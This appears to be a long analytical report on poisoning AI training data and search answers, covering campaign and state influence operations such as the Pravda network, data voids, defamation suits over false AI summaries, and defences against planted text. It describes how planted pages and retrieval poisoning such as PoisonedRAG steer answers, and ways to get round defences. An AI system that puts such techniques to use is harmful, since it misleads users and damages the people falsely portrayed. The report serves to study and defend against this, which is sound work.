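Some activists poison training data because they object to how AI companies collect it, or to AI development in general. The Poison Fountain project encourages website owners to serve corrupted text to AI crawlers. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures slightly so that an image generator trained on enough of them learns to confuse one kind of object with another. Glaze, from the same university, makes an artist's style harder to copy.

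These projects try to make models worse, or to make it riskier to take material without permission, rather than to make a chatbot say something in particular about a company, a politician or a cause. A project that feeds crawlers bad computer code, for example, could fully succeed without changing any answers about those subjects.

To damage a model's general quality, protesters have to corrupt a noticeable fraction of its training data, so a great many websites would have to join them. Planting a false claim about an obscure subject might take far fewer pages.

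Organised editing of Wikipedia is closer to belief poisoning, because the editors decide what an article says about a subject. Advocacy groups and public-relations firms did this long before chatbots existed, but such edits can now influence AI answers. Caucus AI, a company that studies how voters use chatbots, found that text added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer about 12 minutes later, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

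Speed matters because Wikipedia volunteers often remove bad edits quickly. A false sentence about a minor official could stay up longer than one about a famous person, because fewer volunteers watch the article. Many small firms and local candidates have no Wikipedia article. The 12-minute test shows that the method is possible, but there is little evidence that activist groups have used it to change AI answers.

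### Candidates for local office

Local candidates tried to change AI answers before the 2026 American elections. Dustin Lloyd ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Missouri's state legislature. When someone asked a chatbot whom to support, it recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. Lloyd shared that focus, but the chatbots had missed it. After he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot switched its recommendation to him, The New York Times reported.

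Lloyd was following advice from a monitoring tool built by Run for Something, a progressive group that recruits young candidates. The tool's advice also included improving his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and starting discussions on Reddit. Lloyd told NOTUS, a political news site, that the tool was very affordable for a grassroots candidate.

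Comparing one answer from before the change with one from after it provides only weak evidence, because chatbots often change their suggestions even when nobody has changed a page, as Fractl's test of brand recommendations showed. There is also no evidence that the new answer won Lloyd any votes. Still, one new page could plausibly change what a chatbot says about a race that few people have written about.

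Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a regional transit board in the Denver area. When voters asked chatbots about the race, they were often told that the position was not a real office. The candidate arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the contest. This information helped every candidate, but his opponents could have filled the same data void with something less honest.

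AI systems also make mistakes about elections when nobody has tried to influence them. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots before Scotland's parliamentary election in May 2026 and found that more than a third of their answers about the vote were inaccurate, The New York Times reported. Some chatbots invented candidates or financial scandals. For a while, chatbots left the Democratic candidate out of their answers about a US Senate race in Mississippi. Amanda Litman, a co-founder of Run for Something, told NOTUS that this happened because there was no well-structured information about the race. A false answer about a local candidate therefore doesn't prove that an opponent planted it.

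There is little evidence about local operatives planting false claims. The candidates in these reports were all trying to improve what AI systems said about them or their races, mostly by putting accurate information on their own sites or in public reference works. Someone could use the same methods to spread a lie about an opponent, but none of these reports documents a local campaign doing so.

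Websites that pose as local newspapers may be one way to change what chatbots say. In 2024 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories from a network of 167 such sites. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers. Axios reported that John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, had created the network. This was part of a Russian operation, though, and there is much less evidence about whether American partisan groups design their own local-news sites to influence AI systems.

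Dewey Square Group, a public-affairs firm in Washington, found that far-right sites and sites with very low factual accuracy were easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual ones. Some of the difference could come from reliable publishers blocking AI crawlers to protect their work, so the finding does not prove that the other sites were trying to influence chatbots.

### Consultants and larger campaigns

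Larger campaigns can buy much more content. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, describes a plan that a consulting firm prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The plan proposed hundreds of policy pages, paid articles on websites that AI systems already cite, and posts on Reddit and YouTube. The firm would then keep testing chatbots and changing the content until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform.

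The plan is good evidence of what consultants offer, but not of whether it works. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and the report does not establish that the campaign bought the service. Such work costs from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands with consulting and paid placements, so an actor with a small budget could afford only the cheaper services.

A large budget doesn't guarantee favourable answers. Tom Steyer, a billionaire, spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's 2026 primary for governor and finished third. Run for Something found that chatbots placed him sixth in lists of candidates on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding. NOTUS reported that the group's case study called these answers a contributing factor in his defeat. But the findings the group shared don't show whether voters acted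 on the answers.

Clear writing may help a candidate's website get cited in AI answers about a well-covered race. In a study for a Democratic-aligned public-relations firm, researchers compared AI answers about the two candidates for the US Senate in Georgia. They found that Senator Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled policy pages were cited more often than his opponent's, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. This is only a correlation, since the candidates differed in many other ways.

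The same researchers found that chatbots would not endorse a candidate, although one did recommend candidates in Lloyd's primary. Different systems or wording could explain the discrepancy. Chatbots may also be more careful about famous races, though nobody seems to have tested that. If they are, local candidates would have more to gain from influencing them.

Estimates of how many voters see such answers vary widely. Caucus AI estimates that at least 16 million voters get election information from AI. Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, told Reuters that about a quarter of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, which would be roughly 60 million people.

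The best evidence that chatbots can change votes comes from a different situation, in which researchers built a chatbot to persuade voters. Before the 2024 presidential election, David Rand of Cornell University and colleagues used it to try to persuade Kamala Harris supporters to back Donald Trump, and Trump supporters to back Harris. Rand told Marketplace that the conversations, which averaged about six minutes, had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad.

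That chatbot argued for one side throughout the conversation. Someone asking who is running for the transit board gets a short summary, which is probably less persuasive. But that person may know nothing else about the candidates, so a single sentence could matter more than it would in a presidential race.

### Israel's websites for chatbots

Governments can spend far more on this than local campaigns. Israel hired a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, under a $46.5 million contract. The firm created websites and posted hundreds of articles defending Israel, including its conduct in Gaza, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). Most of the sites averaged a few hundred visitors a month, but people were not the main audience. Parscale's agreement with Israel listed influencing chatbot answers as a goal. The contract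 also covered work such as text messages and digital advertising.

Evidence that the sites change chatbots' answers is mixed. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT cited none of Parscale's sites, even though the question used wording from one of them. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) reports that Drop Site News asked another chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. The chatbot answered "Yes", and its top source was one of Parscale's sites. Each result is a single answer, which is weak evidence about how often the sites affect what people read.

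The sites could also influence models through training. Seven of them appeared 294 times in Common Crawl's July 2026 index, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). If those pages survived text extraction and filtering as often as the comment pages Graf and colleagues tested, about 12 of the 294 would reach a training corpus. Well-written articles might survive more often, and later crawls could add more pages, but the archive entries alone do not show that any model learned from them.

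Israel also paid a production company in New York for a website in the name of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that does not seem to exist. The Guardian found that the site published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, between 6 and 14 August 2026. Nearly every headline began with a question that someone might ask a chatbot. The company had received $900,000 by then, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026).

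Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* reports that, in tests by Politico, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site when answering neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. These subjects have enormous coverage, so the site did not need a data void to get cited. But a citation does not show that the site changed the overall answer, and Politico noted that it does not show the site affected the models' training either.

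News coverage soon made the site less useful. When The Guardian asked ChatGPT about the institute's research, the answer linked to four reports but included a warning about a controversy over the institute's funding and purpose. The production company says it was hired to publish accurate, sourced facts. A notice at the bottom of every page disclosed the connection to Israel, but someone reading only the AI answer would not see it.

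The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of Israel still rose from 53% to 60% in a year, Axios reported in April 2026. Israeli officials told the news site Ynet in July that the wider effort to influence American opinion had failed. The war and Israel's policies also affect opinion, so the polls cannot show whether the websites slowed this rise or had no effect.

Much of this work would be cheap to copy on a smaller scale. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the institute's reports through an AI-detection program, which classed 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Such programs make mistakes, but the speed of publication also suggests heavy use of AI. A campaign group with a few hundred dollars could generate as much text about a local dispute, but it would still have to get AI systems to find it.

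### The Pravda network and NewsGuard's audits

The largest known operation of this kind is the Pravda network, a group of websites that present pro-Kremlin material as news. It launched in April 2022 and had about 150 sites in dozens of languages by March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model whose developers excluded the network from its training data, cites estimates that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspect that their main purpose is to influence AI systems, a tactic the researchers call LLM grooming. The network's full cost is unknown, but its scale is far beyond what a small-budget actor could manage.

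In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard concluded that the network was distorting AI answers by flooding search results and web crawlers with falsehoods.

A later audit found that six of ten chatbots repeated a false story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The Decoder reported that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing the network's websites directly, it cited the network's social media posts. Having many outlets can therefore help an operation survive when an AI company blocks some of them.

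In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Anthropic's Claude, which had been one of the best performers in earlier audits. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to the kind of questions ordinary users ask. Each time, it cited Russian state-affiliated media, including sites in the Pravda network. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar questions. At that rate, three or more of 20 answers would cite them by chance about 4% of the time. Some of the increase could also come from harder questions, because NewsGuard uses new false claims in each audit.

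By then the network had nearly 300 active sites and had published 6.3 million articles in 2025. Marc Faddoul, who directs the nonprofit AI Forensics, suggested another reason Claude might find the sites. News stories about the network link to them, and search engines can treat those links as a sign of importance.

### Data voids as another explanation

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, questioned whether the network appears in AI answers because it publishes so much. They put 13 questions about Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 cited the site in support of the false claim.

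If sheer volume were responsible, the researchers argued, Pravda sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, the citations came from narrow questions:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Matched to very specific Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
| Broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

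The stories included claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, with details that no reputable source had covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because little else was available. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones, and failing to separate answers that endorsed a false claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

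Their own study was small. Its 416 queries were 13 questions repeated 32 times each, all on a single day in April 2025. Nearly all of the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so the result may depend partly on how one company's search worked. Citations also show little about what a model learned in training, because training leaves no links to the sources. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

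NewsGuard and Alyukov's group measured partly different things, since NewsGuard tested how chatbots respond to falsehoods already in circulation, while Alyukov's group also examined when Pravda sites appear as sources. A network that publishes millions of articles can still depend on data voids, because many of its stories contain invented details that nobody else has written about. Lawfare describes propagandists exploiting data voids by repeating specific terms across fringe websites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids. On this view, publishing in volume creates more false stories and keeps them online, and the lack of other coverage allows them into chatbots' answers.

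The data-void explanation is the more worrying one because it puts influence within reach of actors with small budgets. A single page can be enough when nothing else answers the question, as the BBC's hot-dog experiment showed, so someone who wants to change answers about one town's roofers doesn't need websites in dozens of languages. If influence required millions of articles, only governments and large companies could afford it.

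Chatbots now reject many false stories from foreign governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, and AI summaries above search results did worse than both. A search engine counted as failing only if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood.

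Those results may not apply to local disputes. NewsGuard's researchers had already investigated all 15 stories, and journalists watch foreign propaganda closely, but few fact-checkers would investigate a false claim about a candidate for a transit board. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

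## Whether the harm falls mainly on little-known people and organisations

Small firms and local candidates are easier to misrepresent in AI answers than famous ones, but they may not suffer most of the harm, because few people ask about them. A false claim in those answers probably damages an obscure target far more than a famous one. Which group suffers more harm in total depends on how often each is attacked, which nobody has measured.

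### Total harm and harm to each target

The harm from a false claim is the product of four numbers:

harm = people who ask × share of answers carrying the claim × share of readers who act on it × loss per person who acts

The first number grows for as long as the claim lasts. The loss can fall on the subject of the claim, such as a roofer who misses out on a job, or on the reader, such as someone who puts off medical treatment.

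Suppose a planted page falsely claims that a local firm cheats its customers, and another makes the same claim about a national brand. All the figures here are invented:

| | Local firm | National brand |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask in a year | 400 | 400,000 |
| Share of answers carrying the claim | 30% | 0.1% |
| People who read the claim | 120 | 400 |
| Share of readers who act on it | 20% | 20% |
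| Customers lost | 24 | 80 |
| Customers lost as a share of people who asked | 6% | 0.02% |

The brand loses more than three times as many customers as the local firm, but the firm loses a share of its potential customers that is 300 times as large. The firm loses 6% (30% × 20%) and the brand loses 0.02% (0.1% × 20%). If fewer people ask, the total damage is smaller, but the firm still loses the same share of its potential customers.

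The example overstates both losses because it assumes that everyone who acts on the claim would otherwise have become a customer. It also assumes that both claims last a year. If the brand gets the claim about it removed after a month, it loses about 7 customers, and the local firm then has the larger total loss as well.

The firm's 30% is close to the 31% of answers in which Guerra and colleagues found their planted pages. The other figures are not based on measurements, and the share of readers who act matters as much as any other figure. If that share were 2% instead of 20%, the local firm would lose two or three customers.

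### Why an obscure target may lose more

Little-known people and organisations have few other pages to compete with a planted one, so a larger share of AI answers repeat the planted claim. Their customers may also be more likely to act on it. Someone who has shopped at a chain for years can weigh a bad report against that experience, but a homeowner who heard of a roofer yesterday has no such experience and can easily call another firm.

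A small firm is also less able to absorb the loss, since it may sell one service in one town. Local candidates have a different problem, because a small shift in votes can change who wins. Suppose 1,000 voters ask chatbots about a council race, a false claim appears in 30% of the answers, and one in ten of those who see it switches to the other candidate. Those 30 switched votes change the margin by 60, which could decide a council seat but would hardly ever decide a statewide race.

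Finally, a false claim about an obscure subject may last longer. Large companies can pay for software that monitors AI answers every day, but a small firm may find out only when a customer mentions the claim, and customers who believe it may never call.

### The solar company that nobody had sued

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is the best-documented example of a business losing customers over a false AI answer. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the company's salespeople noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had cancelled after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued it.

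Google's system appears to have made this mistake without anyone planting a page, and most of the other lawsuits over AI answers also concern the systems' own errors. These cases therefore don't show how often manipulation succeeds. But they are useful evidence of what happens after a false answer appears, because readers can't tell how the error got there.

The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) describes four customers who withdrew between 3 and 11 March 2025. A nonprofit organisation cancelled a solar project and a lighting project worth about $174,000 together. Another customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the claim was false. The other two withdrew from a deal worth about $40,000 and a proposal worth about $26,000.

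The four total about $390,000, or nearly $98,000 per customer. A business that sells something expensive can therefore lose a lot when a few people believe a false answer. At that average, the 24 customers in the invented example would represent about $2.3 million in sales.

Wolf River also claims much larger losses. It told Google it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). These are a litigant's own estimates and should be treated with caution. The four cancellations are better evidence because the customers gave reasons, and a fifth customer sent the company a screenshot of Google's answer. But the complaint doesn't include the number of people who saw the claim and bought solar panels anyway, so we can't use it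 to work out what share of readers act on a false answer.

The claim also spread beyond Google. In February 2025, a Reddit user repeated that the attorney general was suing the company. Its chief executive told The New York Times that some competitors brought up the invented lawsuit with potential clients. The formula above leaves out people who hear a claim second-hand, so it can understate the harm. Posts like the one on Reddit can also become sources for later AI answers.

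### Thin coverage also leads to accidental errors

Google's search box suggested adding the word "lawsuit" to Wolf River's name, but there was no such lawsuit. Two of the AI summary's four sources were the attorney general's announcement of a case against other solar companies and a radio station's report on that case. According to the complaint, neither mentioned Wolf River.

UTS (2026) reports that Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to the names of two medium-sized publishers in Munich, which produced a summary linking them to scams. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) explains that the system had confused them with other companies that did have questionable practices.

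In another case, Microsoft's Bing combined the biographies of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that Bing connected the two biographies with the word "however", as if they described the same person.

These mistakes plausibly share a cause. When a system finds little that answers a question about an obscure name, it may use pages about a similar name or business. If so, the lack of coverage that helps someone plant a false claim also makes accidental ones more likely. But a few lawsuits cannot show that obscure people suffer such errors more often, and well-known people have sued over them too.

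### How hard it is to get a false answer corrected

Wolf River's employees first saw the false claim in September 2024. They tried to correct it with Google's tools, failed, and sued in March 2025. A Google spokesperson said the company had acted quickly to fix the problem. But in November 2025, The New York Times found that a search for the firm's name and the word "complaint" still produced the claim that the attorney general was suing it. Correcting the answer to one search may therefore not remove the claim from others.

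The lawsuit also moved slowly. In its first ten months, the two sides mostly argued about which court should hear it. In January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to the state court where it had started, because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist with a large online following, got a faster result from Meta. He sued in April 2025 over false claims that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. The Star reports that Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on its AI. The two cases involve different companies and facts, so this is only weak evidence that prominent people get quicker redress. Starbuck's case against Google has taken longer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge allowed it to proceed in July 2026.

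The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after its AI summary falsely described him as a sex offender. He lost a concert because of the summary, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that the summary no longer appears.

American law gives little-known people one advantage. A private figure must show only that the company was negligent, while a public figure must show reckless disregard for the truth. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes Wolf River's case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure and can point to specific lost contracts.

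Many small businesses could not do that. Wolf River is Minnesota's largest solar contractor and employs a general counsel, and its customers had cancelled signed contracts. A roofer whose potential customers never call has no cancelled contracts to show a court, and might not be able to afford a lawyer. Very few people have sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts only nine such claims in American courts by June 2026. The most vulnerable targets are probably less likely than others to appear in court records.

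The two newest claims involve a distortion of real events. Sergii Grybniak settled with the American securities regulator, which had accused him of fraud. A court found that he had failed to register an offering, but did not find fraud. He says Google's and X's AI systems reported that it did. Someone who wanted to hurt a competitor could try to achieve the same effect by publishing a slightly exaggerated account of a real dispute.

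### A German ruling and what it means for planted text

German courts have gone further than American ones. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims about the two publishers and to pay 80% of the legal costs, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. Google said it would appeal.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the Munich court's reasoning. German law had treated search engines as indirect participants, liable for other people's pages only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. Courts had spared them broader duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court held that AI summaries are not essential in this way, since ordinary links already make the web usable. It also treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the system had composed claims that appeared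 in none of the cited pages.

It is unclear how this would apply to a planted page. Such a page does contain the false claim, so Google could argue that it only reported what someone else wrote. But the court also relied on the fact that AI summaries judge and reword their sources, which would also be true of a summary based on planted text. Other German cases may settle the matter. Vetrugno notes that a ruling in Hamm can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

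According to Chambers' *Defamatory AI Summaries*, the Munich court thought it reasonable to expect Google to review its summaries, at least automatically, before showing them. A program that compared each answer with its sources might have caught the mistakes about Wolf River and the Munich publishers, but it would not catch a planted claim, because the answer and its source would agree. The target of a planted page could also sue whoever wrote it, but would first have to find out who that was.

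### Who believes a false answer

In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist, the only person known to have read the answer, doubted it and quickly found that it was untrue. A Georgia court dismissed Walters' lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2025, ruling that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the statement as fact (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman's blog).

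Wolf River's customers reacted very differently. A journalist writing about a lawsuit has a professional reason to check an allegation, but someone choosing a solar installer can avoid the risk by choosing another company, and may see little point in checking. A person doesn't have to fully believe a claim to act on it. A 20% chance that a contractor cheats its customers would put many people off.

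Few readers seem to check the sources, as the browsing data from American households and the Reuters Institute's survey suggested. Techdirt cites a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that people click on Google's results less often when the page includes an AI summary. Chambers reports that evidence in the Munich case also showed that very few people click through to a summary's sources. The court compared AI summaries to newspaper headlines, which can make a publisher liable even if readers never reach the article.

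Google argued in the Munich case that its users could check the links and knew they should not trust AI answers blindly, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The court rejected this, partly because the summary carried no warning that it might be unreliable. The disclaimer on the summary about Wolf River appeared only if people clicked "Show more", Wolf River complains, and contained advice to consult a professional about legal matters but no warning that the claims might be false.

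Opening the source pages also helps less when someone has planted the claim. A reader who opened the pages behind the Wolf River summary could have noticed that two of them never mentioned the company, but a planted page contains the same claim in more detail. To discover the problem, a reader would have to contact the firm or look for other sources, which may not exist on an obscure topic.

### What persuasion experiments can and cannot show

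Experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds, but those experiments don't measure how much a planted claim persuades readers. The chatbot that Rand and colleagues built to persuade American voters could answer each objection with another argument, whereas a planted claim usually gets only a sentence or two.

But voters in 2024 already had strong opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, whereas most people have no opinion about a roofer they have just heard of. They may also see an AI system's answer about the roofer as neutral information and be less wary of it than of a political argument.

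The experiment also measured political preferences, and hiring a roofer is a different kind of decision, although a homeowner who has not yet signed a contract can change their mind as freely as a voter can. A more relevant experiment would ask participants to choose among several unfamiliar firms, insert a false claim into the AI answers that half the participants read, and compare the two groups' choices. The difference would directly estimate the share of people who act on the claim, which could replace the 20% in the invented example.

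### Smaller languages

Speakers of less widely used languages may face a similar disadvantage to small firms. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* argues that planted text could more easily saturate the web in a language with little online writing. For example, ten thousand planted pages would be about 0.0003% of the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix of web pages, but about 1% of the text in a language with a million pages.

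The researchers did not test this, and their filters kept only English text. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because the effect of planted text on their models depended mostly on its amount and much less on its share of the training data. A multilingual model answering in another language might also use accurate information it learned in English, but it might repeat a planted English claim too.

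The argument may be stronger for AI search. Many people could ask a health question in a language with a few million speakers, while very few good pages answer it. The first two numbers in the formula would both be high, whereas for a local roofer only the share of answers is high. A false claim could also last longer, because few moderators and fact-checkers may read the language. But the system may find better sources if it also searches in English.

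### Why famous subjects may still suffer more in total

The main argument against the view that the harm falls mainly on little-known people and organisations is that far more people ask about famous ones. In the invented example, the brand would lose fewer customers than the local firm only if the claim appeared in less than 0.03% of answers about the brand, or about one in 3,300. An attack on the brand could therefore change very few answers and still reach more people than a successful attack on the local firm.

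A false claim can also succeed on a narrow question about a well-known subject, as happened with the planted pages about real technology fairs and summits. Suppose 400,000 people ask about a hotel chain, and 2% of them ask about bedbugs at one branch. That is 8,000 people, 20 times as many as ask about the local firm. If nobody else has written about bedbugs at that branch, a false claim about them could appear in a large share of the answers those people get.

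Breaking news is even more dangerous, because many more people suddenly start searching while reliable pages are lacking. Reporters usually fill these gaps as they publish more, so the harm may be brief, but thousands of people can read a false claim before then.

False health claims can do more harm to each person affected. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that bad advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Nobody alleges that anyone planted this advice. But if 100,000 people asked about a condition and 0.1% of the answers contained a false claim, 100 people would see it. If one in twenty of them acted on it, five might delay treatment, which would be worse than a roofer losing 24 jobs.

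False claims about an obscure topic can also harm people who are not obscure in any relevant sense. Guerra and colleagues describe a made-up supplement called Ulvexa, whose promoter praises it on a forum for parents and urges them to look it up. The promoter creates both the topic and the interest in it. The victims are the parents and children, not a little-known firm. Few people would have searched for Ulvexa on their own, but an attacker who can stir up interest can reach beyond the small audience that an obscure topic normally has.

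The number of attacks could outweigh all of this. If people planted false claims about 1,000 local firms for every national brand, and each attack worked as in the example, the local firms would lose 24,000 customers in total and the brand would lose 80. Attacks on small firms cost less, so they may be more common, but each one also brings less profit. Too few attacks on named rivals have been documented to estimate the actual ratio of local to national targets.

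### What little-known firms and candidates can gain

The same conditions that expose obscure people and organisations to false claims also make it cheap for them to publish true ones. Local candidates have corrected AI answers or filled gaps in them with a question-and-answer page or a reference entry. In the example, a truthful recommendation that appeared in 30% of answers and influenced a fifth of readers would bring the local firm 24 customers, as many as it would lose to the false claim.

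Most of those customers would come from other local firms, so the town's roofers as a group would gain little. Their customers might gain more, since an accurate page could help them find a better or cheaper roofer. Among the roofers, the benefit goes to firms that know about AI search and have time to write for it. A good roofer who relies on word of mouth could lose work to a competitor's self-promotion even if all of it is true.

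## What makes manipulation harder and more expensive

Language models have made text almost free to produce, and no defence is likely to change that. Defenders can still make planted text harder to publish, get it removed sooner, or increase the risk for whoever pays for it. But researchers have tested few of the proposed measures, and some would do more harm to an honest roofer with a single web page than to a rival with $14 to spend on planted text.

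### Accounts, posting limits and moderators

Planted text usually starts on someone else's website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests that site owners require people to log in, limit how often they post, and use tools that flag repetitive comments. The researchers did not test these measures, but the measures would be easy to spread because WordPress runs most comment pages. The default settings on the researchers' private copies of WordPress let anyone comment without an account. A stricter default could protect many sites whose owners never change the settings.

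Posting limits mainly make it harder to post in volume. On a site that allows two posts a day, 20 articles take one account ten days, or ten accounts one day. A limit doesn't stop a single post, which may be enough in a data void, or someone who leaves one comment on each of 6,000 blogs. Each blog's owner would see only one odd comment, though a spam filter shared between the blogs could detect the pattern.

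Account checks make it more expensive to start posting, but sellers of GEO services already own accounts with years of history. Checks on an account's history and the timing of its posts could still expose these accounts, but Liu and colleagues warn that nobody knows how many manipulated posts such checks would catch or how many honest ones they would flag. For example, a check for sudden changes of subject might flag a roofer who has posted about gutters for years and then writes about a daughter's illness.

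Stricter rules also block some of a site's most useful posts. A customer may be willing to criticise a local firm only anonymously, and a patient with a rare side effect may have no posting history. The ban on new peptide posts in Reddit's biohacking forum had the same drawback.

### Cleaning the training data

The same paper proposes three changes to how developers prepare web pages for training. The researchers tested none of them, though their measurements give some idea of what each might do.

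Developers could judge comments separately from the rest of a page, and either discard them or filter them more strictly. Discarding all comments would prevent almost all manipulation through them, but the model would also lose technical advice, corrections and customers' experiences. It also wouldn't filter out a false page that the roofer's rival published on its own website.

Developers could also record where text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post. If a developer kept only half of these pages, an outsider would have to post about 12,600 comments instead of 6,300 to place 250 documents. But the developer would also lose half the genuine comments, so if everything written about a small firm is on such pages, the planted share would stay the same.

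Finally, developers could compare copies of a page saved at different times and treat newly added user text as riskier. This should work well against a false sentence inserted into Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, because the sentence would be missing from the next copy if an editor removed it. It would work less well on a busy forum, where new text appears every day, or against someone who leaves a comment up for several months.

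### Choosing sources for an answer

AI search companies can act faster because they choose sources again for every answer. Liu and colleagues recommend, as untested ideas, limiting how much any one website contributes, ranking pages partly by where they come from, and watching for suspicious timing.

In their experiments, twenty articles about one invented product received 128 citations in what were probably 50 answers. If the system could cite each website only once per answer, the total could not have exceeded the number of answers. But a buyer can get around this limit by spreading posts across several sites, as the $14 seller did with 13 posts on five sites. A check on timing might have caught those posts, since they all appeared within 28 minutes.

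Making AI systems wait before they cite new pages would give moderators time to remove planted ones. A month's delay would have blocked nearly every citation in the first week of the researchers' tests. It would also hide a notice about Saturday's street fair until after the fair. Someone planning to smear a council candidate could get around the delay by publishing a month earlier, at little extra cost.

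Researchers have tested some more elaborate defences on retrieval systems, which Yang and colleagues review. Many of these defences respond to attacks like PoisonedRAG, in which five planted texts per question, in a collection of millions of documents, produced the attacker's answer 90–97% of the time. The defences work in different ways:

- RobustRAG has the model answer separately from each document and then combines the answers, so a few bad documents cannot dominate. The cost rises with the number of documents, because each needs its own answer.
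- TrustRAG groups documents by meaning, looks for those that don't fit the main groups, and then checks suspicious ones against each other and the model's own knowledge.
- GRADA gives documents a higher rank if they resemble many others, and a lower rank if they stand alone.

All three should work best when honest documents outnumber planted ones. If a roofer has three genuine pages and a rival plants ten, the planted pages may become the main group, and the system could treat the roofer's own website as the outlier.

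Yang and colleagues' own defence, which balances the documents for and against on controversial questions, relies on a small classifier to label the top 20 search results. If the system can't fill a category, it looks as far down as the 50th result. The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing five documents after they had planted one-sided material. Scores closer to zero are more balanced:

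| How the system chose its documents | Score when planted documents argued in favour | Score when they argued against |
|---|---|---|
| The five best matches | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.33 | −0.23 |
| Five that differed in content | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Two for, two against and one neutral | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| The same, with a warning to the model about unbalanced sources | +0.02 | +0.02 |

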